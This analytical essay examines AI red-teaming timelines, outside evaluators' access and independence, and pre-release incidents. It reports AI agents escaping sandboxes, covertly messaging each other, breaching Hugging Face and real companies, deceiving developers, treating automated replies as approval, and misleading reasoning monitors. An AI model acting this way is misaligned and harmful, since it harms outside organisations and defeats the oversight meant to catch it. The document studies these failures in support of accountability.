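Red-team findings can change a release only if testers have enough time to find problems. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners, and its safety team had rehearsed the tests and arranged a fallback model. But a member of that team told the Post that the company was rethinking its approach.

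The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's newer models were getting only days to test them. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

Automation does make the comparison with GPT-4 less damning. A script can send more prompts in an afternoon than a person could type in months. Automation is less helpful to an expert who needs time to learn what a new model can do and to think of better questions.

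Some automated tests have also become slow. The UK AI Security Institute had AI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. A team with one week could complete about four such runs in a row. It could do many at the same time, but would have less chance to learn from one run before starting the next.

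Finding no serious problems is less informative when the testing schedule is short, though a short schedule doesn't prove that OpenAI missed anything dangerous. A company that sets a launch date before testing largely determines how much evidence it will have.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, despite doubts from some of its expert testers. These testers talk to each model before launch, and some thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update.

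None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against favourable results. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. Users soon noticed the model's excessive flattery, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In a review published that May, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. The promise is sensible but hard to apply, because testers may often find something slightly odd in a new model. A company could require a specific test for each such doubt and hold the release until the result came in.

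The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra seventeen months later is consistent with that promise, since it concerned the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. But by then OpenAI also had test scores to support the objection, and the promise matters most when testers have no such scores.

### The UK institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model went outside its assignment and completed a supply chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

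GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's tests gave a much more favourable impression. In one, staff planted decoy targets near very difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

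Both sets of results can be right because the tasks were different. OpenAI's test had two decoys in the equipment around a hacking puzzle, while the institute's simulation included developers to deceive and open-source projects to tamper with. The institute also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Still, anyone who knew only about OpenAI's decoy test would have formed too favourable a view of the model.

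The institute (AISI) published its own post on these findings on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* had already discussed some of the results in early September. OpenAI may well have known about them before launch. It released the model with monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, but it attributed the monitoring's design to its internal use of Astra.

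OpenAI also revised the system card on 9 September to warn more explicitly that a test without failures doesn't establish that the model will behave reliably elsewhere. OpenAI did not say what prompted the revision. If the institute's results did, their visible effect was on the wording of the system card.

The institute normally publishes its results after a model's release, even when it tests the model beforehand. Its "pre-deployment evaluation" of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The company can still use the results if the institute shares them privately in time, but early customers have to decide whether to trust a model before they can see them.

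The results from the Zero Energy network came out on 1 December 2026, when customers already had both models that had broken into it, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Publishing them before the releases would probably have changed little, since OpenAI had already rated both models Critical. The results were more useful to organisations that might be attacked. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error had given the models an easier start than the institute intended.

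### Why the record cannot give a rate

Public cases cannot show what share of serious findings stop or delay a release, because companies rarely disclose models they decided not to release. Most people heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper reported on it. A company that drops a model months before launch, while it is known only by an internal code name, usually has no reason to tell anyone.

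Companies also choose what to report about the models they do release. Ahmad and colleagues list details a developer "might choose to disclose", including selected examples that influenced its decisions. A company could leave out an objection it overruled, and confidentiality terms may prevent the tester from mentioning it.

The same company conduct can look very different to outsiders depending on which cases become public. Suppose testers object strongly to ten models, and the company cancels four and releases six. The true cancellation rate is 40%. If the company announces only one cancellation, outsiders see one objection and one cancellation, or 100%. If the company announces nothing but a former employee reveals one cancellation and all six overruled objections, outsiders see one cancellation in seven objections, or 14%.

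Counting patches doesn't show whether red-team findings could have delayed a release. Suppose testers find a jailbreak on Monday, the company fixes it on Wednesday, and the model comes out on Friday as planned. The record would look the same whether the company would have waited months if the fix had failed or released the model on Friday regardless.

Cases are informative when a fix failed or nobody could confirm by the launch date that it worked. GPT-5.5 comes close, because OpenAI offered it to customers even though the UK institute had been unable to check the final safeguards against the institute's universal jailbreak. This suggests that OpenAI accepted an unverified fix on that occasion, but one case is little evidence of what it would do if a fix had clearly failed.

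Red-teaming can also influence a release without producing any findings. Engineers who expect a skilled team to attack their model may fix its obvious weaknesses beforehand or ask for more time. The testers then find less, which makes red-teaming appear less influential than it was.

### Records that would settle it

If a company opened a log of red-team findings and its responses before testing began, it would be much easier to tell whether the findings changed a release. Each entry would give the date of the finding, who made it, the exact version and safeguards they tested, and how serious they thought it was. It would include any recommendation to delay the release, in the testers' own words. It would also record what the company did, who decided, and whether anyone repeated the test on the version customers received.

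The log should also record the planned release date, every later change to it and the reason for each change, since companies rarely publish their plans. It should include models that the company never released, under a code name if necessary, because the existing record leaves them out.

Medicine has faced a similar problem, because drug companies could publish favourable trials and withhold the rest. Since 2005, the leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling patients. AI companies have no equivalent gatekeeper, so a regulator or a large customer would have to require the log.

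The ratings of seriousness would need a common scale. Anthropic has proposed one for jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find or obtain it. With such scores, one could check whether companies respond more strongly to worse findings, or mainly to findings that reach a newspaper or a government.

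The company shouldn't be the only one to assign the scores. Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor, but the US government took it seriously enough to restrict the model. A log should include both the tester's rating and the company's, because their disagreements are some of the most useful entries.

Companies could reasonably object that a detailed log could teach attackers how to repeat a jailbreak, and that lawyers might use a frank recommendation against the company in court. Staff could respond by putting less in writing, which would make the log worse than the informal notes it replaced. Giving the full log to a regulator and publishing only dates, ratings and responses after a few months would reduce the danger from attackers but do little about the fear of lawsuits.

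Even a complete log would leave some doubt about why a model was delayed, because a company may have several reasons at once. But with enough entries, one could compare releases that had serious unresolved findings with releases that had none. If both groups met their planned dates equally often, the findings probably did not affect release dates.

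## The independence and access of outside testers

Outside testers need access to find problems and independence to report them. Companies tend to use the word "independent" for both, so they can give the same label to a consultancy they pay and a nonprofit that refuses their money.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to some or all of what its staff can see. The published terms are detailed enough to examine one by one.

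### The parts of independence

A company that selects its own testers can leave out the ones it expects to be harsh, perhaps without meaning to. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each person whom Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends to OpenAI's offices also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are ordinary grounds, but it decides how to apply them.

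Payment is easier to check. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and desks. Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator in September, has much closer financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better but says that neither exists yet. That is a fair reason to start by paying the evaluator directly, but a weaker reason to continue doing so.

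Whoever chooses what testers examine decides which problems they are likely to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to test a particular capability, but a team that OpenAI has asked to test hacking won't examine how the model responds to a suicidal user.

The right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. Suppose a company hires five testers who work separately, and each would approve a risky model 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time. A favourable report from one tester chosen in advance divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. But suppose the company can block reports and publishes only a favourable one. A risky model has a 41% chance of getting at least one favourable report from the five, and an acceptable model is almost certain to get one. Learning only that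 a favourable report exists therefore divides the odds by about 2.4. This is true even if every tester is honest and the published report is accurate about what that tester saw.

Testers may also soften a report to keep their access. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be judging OpenAI's work while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next stage. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because an organisation that exists to study the most advanced models can do little without access to them. A contract could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the tester finds.

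### Access without independence, and the reverse

METR has tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, which it could do because the developers publish the models' weights. METR had a lot of independence, since neither developer could punish a bad report by cutting it off. But its access was limited, because it couldn't learn from the weights what happened during training or what the developers noticed and decided to ignore.

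Company employees have more access than outside testers but less independence. They can read internal messages, look at training records and ask colleagues what went wrong, but the company pays them and can dismiss them.

Access covers what testers may see and whom they may talk to. An API lets testers see only a model's answers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes deeper access necessary, including to a model's internal workings. Conversations with staff can reveal problems that testers might never think to look for in the records, such as a monitor that failed last month.

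Companies usually attach conditions to deeper access, and some of these can reduce testers' independence. If testers work on company computers, the company may be able to watch them. A company that knows the test questions could train its model on them, or at least prepare a response to the findings. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator's privacy gets too little attention because most research has focused on protecting the company's secrets from the evaluator.

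Google DeepMind is trying a technical remedy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. In principle, such an environment can run a test without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the evaluator. This suits a fixed set of questions, but it would do much less for an evaluator who wants to ask staff about their concerns.

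### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to match that commitment. Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

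Anthropic soon described the idea in more detail in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

Both companies then signed the White House accord of 29 September, which requires less. As quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, which a company could do without giving anyone a place to work in its offices.

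### METR at Anthropic

Six METR researchers now have company computers, office space and internal tools at Anthropic, roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic announced this on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publish assessments of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as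 long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

Only METR has this arrangement. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. That is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable in the meantime.

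Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair as far as access goes, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Its regulator can also order it to change its practices, which METR cannot do to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, each organisation having its own subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as offering internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs". These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

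Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Claims this specific are useful to an assessor because evidence can count against them. But they also limit the assessment, since Apollo could confirm all four and still learn little about whether OpenAI rushes its releases, for example.

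METR has more choice in its assignment. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing what its developers wanted. It gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited written reasoning. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should give OpenAI a small incentive not to refuse unreasonably.

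Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable, but the public shouldn't count it as an outside check in the same sense as the other three.

The table compares the agreements as the parties describe them. Dashes mark unknowns.

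| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | – | – | – |
| Duration | – | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, with monitoring planned next | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models' internal activity during training |
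| Staff contact | As with a colleague in alignment risk, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | – | A designated contact; wider terms unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined beforehand, according to Anthropic | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
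| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; METR may criticise redactions | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Findings after redaction | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |

Among other restrictions, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so customers won't hear from Transluce before launch about anything alarming it finds in an unreleased model.

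However, the complete, unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions there. This may be the most useful term in the agreement because it gives the committee a source of information besides management's briefings, though managers still control much of what Transluce sees.

### What redaction leaves out

METR published its first high-access assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

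METR also states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment. This seems inconsistent with the narrow, predefined categories Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. METR may have done this assessment under separate terms, or the categories may be broader than "narrow" suggests. Either way, readers had to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

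METR reduced the problem by listing important evidence it could and could not discuss, and by disclosing whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing. This is far better than a report that only looks complete, but it doesn't let anyone else check the reasoning.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo can see the gap in the logs, it can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account before publishing it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

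OpenAI's rule keeps an employee's claim out of the evaluator's report when the employee knows something that the records don't contain. There is a decent argument for the rule, since employees can be wrong and an evaluator who publishes office gossip will mislead people. But the evaluator could report such a claim as unconfirmed, as journalists do.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which may well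 deter employees with complaints about management.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen based on which safety claims matter most. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and seek official statements about things they hear informally.

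Ahmad has a point about depth, since a team that can study checkpoints and training records for four months may learn more about one question than six people with free access to the building. Narrow assessments are also easier to finish and repeat. But Altman promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. By the end of November, OpenAI had started something worthwhile but had not kept the promise.

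The lack of standards is only a partial excuse. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a standard on the conditions for outside evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it works under. OpenAI could also have copied the terms Anthropic announced a month earlier.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

At the start of October, before OpenAI signed these agreements, news broke that it had dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing some to an outside AI safety organisation. The reports did not identify the information or the organisation.

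Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, for which METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

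Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much with outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in, and warned that communications about the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak.

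OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They did not describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

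Outsiders cannot determine whether OpenAI was justified in firing the three safety researchers. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and good intentions don't make a leak harmless. But OpenAI has asked people to believe in a breach that it won't describe. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noted that the company's statement did not make clear whether the researchers knew what the additional breach was. He also found that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but this is weak evidence because those commentators had not seen the investigation either.

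Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made embedded evaluation harder at OpenAI. An employee who meets an assessor now has to wonder which answer could get them fired. Written rules on what staff may share would help, as would a promise not to fire anyone for following them. The Safety and Security Committee, which also received the letter, could examine the investigation and report whether its evidence supported the dismissals.

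### Testers with no agreement

Most people who test AI models have no arrangement with the company. They use the ordinary product and publish what they like, which makes them more independent than any embedded evaluator. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) describes a 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a commercial model.

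Outside testers can lose their access or face legal action. Someone who asks for bomb instructions to see whether a model refuses looks just like someone who wants to build a bomb, so the company may close the account halfway through the study. The company might also sue. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a US government report, lists possible claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement and getting round a system's controls.

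Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should promise not to sue researchers over good-faith work that follows agreed disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding third party AI research* draws on a review of seven large AI companies' policies, access provisions and enforcement. It points out that companies control the accounts researchers need and often block requests that would expose a safety problem. Many speakers at the 2024 workshop also supported stronger protections.

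A safe harbour can prevent much of the abuse by criminals posing as researchers if it protects people for their conduct rather than their job titles. It could cover people who promptly report what they find and don't harm users or look at their data, and universities could vouch for those who need to send a lot of suspicious prompts. A company would still protect some criminals and penalise some legitimate researchers. Its promise also wouldn't bind prosecutors, so full protection needs a change in the law.

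Researchers who find a flaw need somewhere to report it. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Software security has had channels like these for years. They may matter even more for AI, because one trick often works on several companies' models, and a report sent to only one company leaves the others unaware.

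Companies mostly offer bounties instead, which pay well for particular attacks. But the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's 2026 jailbreak prize barred successful entrants from warning users or OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic and other companies are developing a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could become part of a shared system if outside researchers can use it too.

### Reasons for keeping testers out

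Companies have real reasons to restrict access. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. NTIA's report also cites the privacy of people whose data an evaluator might see.

The security argument is strongest for model weights and working attacks, which can do great damage if they leak. It is weaker for conversations and internal messages, since companies already trust many employees with those. Six more people under the same security rules add some risk, but not an obviously unacceptable amount.

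Trade secrets are harder to deal with because, as a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters, the same information can be valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. For example, competitors would want to know how far AI speeds up a company's research, and so would anyone trying to judge how quickly the technology might get out of control. Architecture is also relevant to both because it can determine whether a model reasons in words that people can read, which affects how well anyone can monitor it. A sensible compromise is to let evaluators see such material but restrict what they publish. Anthropic does this for much of its confidential research but not for architecture.

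Privacy justifies keeping customers' names and conversations from outsiders, but withholding all customer data limits what outsiders can check. OpenAI's researchers had to compare their tests with real ChatGPT traffic to discover that the tests had missed a rise in extremist content. METR cannot make that comparison at Anthropic without customer data. Anthropic could run METR's searches itself and return only the counts, but METR would then have to trust that Anthropic ran them properly.

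Companies also benefit commercially from keeping embarrassing findings secret, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from legitimate reasons for secrecy. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks. Apollo's term, which stops OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, is a good safeguard. It would be stronger if someone other than OpenAI decided what counts as confidential.

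### From access to evidence

More access doesn't automatically produce better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results of these programmes are useful. Part of the difficulty is scale. If evaluators can open any of 100 million transcripts from a training run and find no sabotage in 10,000 chosen at random, then by the rule of three as many as 30,000 transcripts could still contain it. Access to the whole collection helps only if evaluators have a good way to search it, and they need to test that search on cases where they know the answer.

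Evidence is also difficult to interpret, even for an evaluator with an employee's access. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings researchers tried.

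Still, some questions need access more than clever methods. Somebody inside the company usually knows whether it ran the tests it promised, whether it switched off a monitor, and whether managers overruled an objection. An embedded evaluator can find out by reading records and asking people, much as an auditor would. For these questions, the limits on staff contact at OpenAI probably hinder evaluators more than the limits on access to models.

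## Risks that arise before any release

Companies now train and test AI agents that run programs, use networks and work for hours without supervision. Such an agent can attack a real computer long before anyone decides whether to release it, so a launch review can come too late. Launch reviews were better suited to chatbots, which generally could do little harm before release because they only wrote text for their testers. In a January 2025 post, METR warned that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing them shortly beforehand is not enough.

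### What a model does before release

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts huge numbers of tasks, many of them requiring tools, so the company gives it a sandbox to work in. Testers then try to draw out its abilities, while staff may already be using it in their own work. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that people in technology companies often let an agent inherit all their permissions because it gets more done that way.

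Harm can start at any stage before release. An agent may break out of a sandbox, misuse an employee's permissions, or learn to cheat because cheating earned it rewards. A launch review can't undo unauthorized access that has already happened, and reviewers may miss cheating that the agent has learned to hide.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The clearest case began with a model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May and June 2026. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in a shared software service, the first on 12 May. By 26 May, one had used the same service to reach the internet without OpenAI's permission.

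An internal team saw signs of both problems in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced it to the messages but decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, but the people in charge of the response didn't know about the message board. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board.

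The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from those 198. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

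Hugging Face found and contained the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

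OpenAI's explanation starts with training, which in some cases had rewarded the agents for cheating. During one training run, they increasingly probed their surroundings. The evaluation also lacked protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later tested agents on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, they were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be a little too favorable, since OpenAI improved its monitors after learning what to look for.

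A board with power only over releases would have had nothing to veto, because nobody proposed releasing this model. A red team that tested OpenAI's products before launch would not have seen it either.

### Claude and the three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Companies run so many tests that they should expect even failures this rare to happen.

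All six runs were hacking exercises at the testing firm Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other and the connection was open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so before the registry removed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed anything.

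Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of that defence. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic reports that it re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with edits that made the internet look more obviously real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it.

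The same assessment covers the January 2026 attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic identified the Mythos 5 incident on 24 July, about six weeks after releasing the model to selected partners. The company had the transcript all along, but nobody had looked at it closely enough. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this serious.

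### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites people familiar with the matter who said Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed them. Irregular was again the outside tester, and an error in setting up the sandbox caused the incident. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's case, where an agent exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

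The software developer Willison (2026) mentions a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Google later confirmed the report.

A specialist firm that works for several companies builds up experience that each would otherwise have to develop alone, but its mistakes can affect all its clients. The public accounts don't establish whether the errors behind the Meta and Google incidents were the same as the one behind Anthropic's.

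### When the test causes the harm

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, for reasons that are hard to remove. Testers switch off safeguards to learn what the model could do without them. They give it difficult tasks that reward persistence, and they may run each task thousands of times. If a task is broken or impossible, a persistent agent will look for another way to finish it. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation can increase the danger, because it can then justify treating real companies as legitimate targets, as Claude did at Irregular.

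According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox without internet access by default and to check the sandbox before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. They should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. A monitor should end any run in which the model goes outside its assignment.

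These are sensible rules, though some are surprisingly basic for companies that had been testing hacking ability for over a year. Isolation would not suit every test, either. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one exercise, and in August it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. Testers may need a realistic setting to learn how an agent behaves, but such a setting can also expose outsiders to harm.

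Monitoring also has weaknesses. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. But those that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

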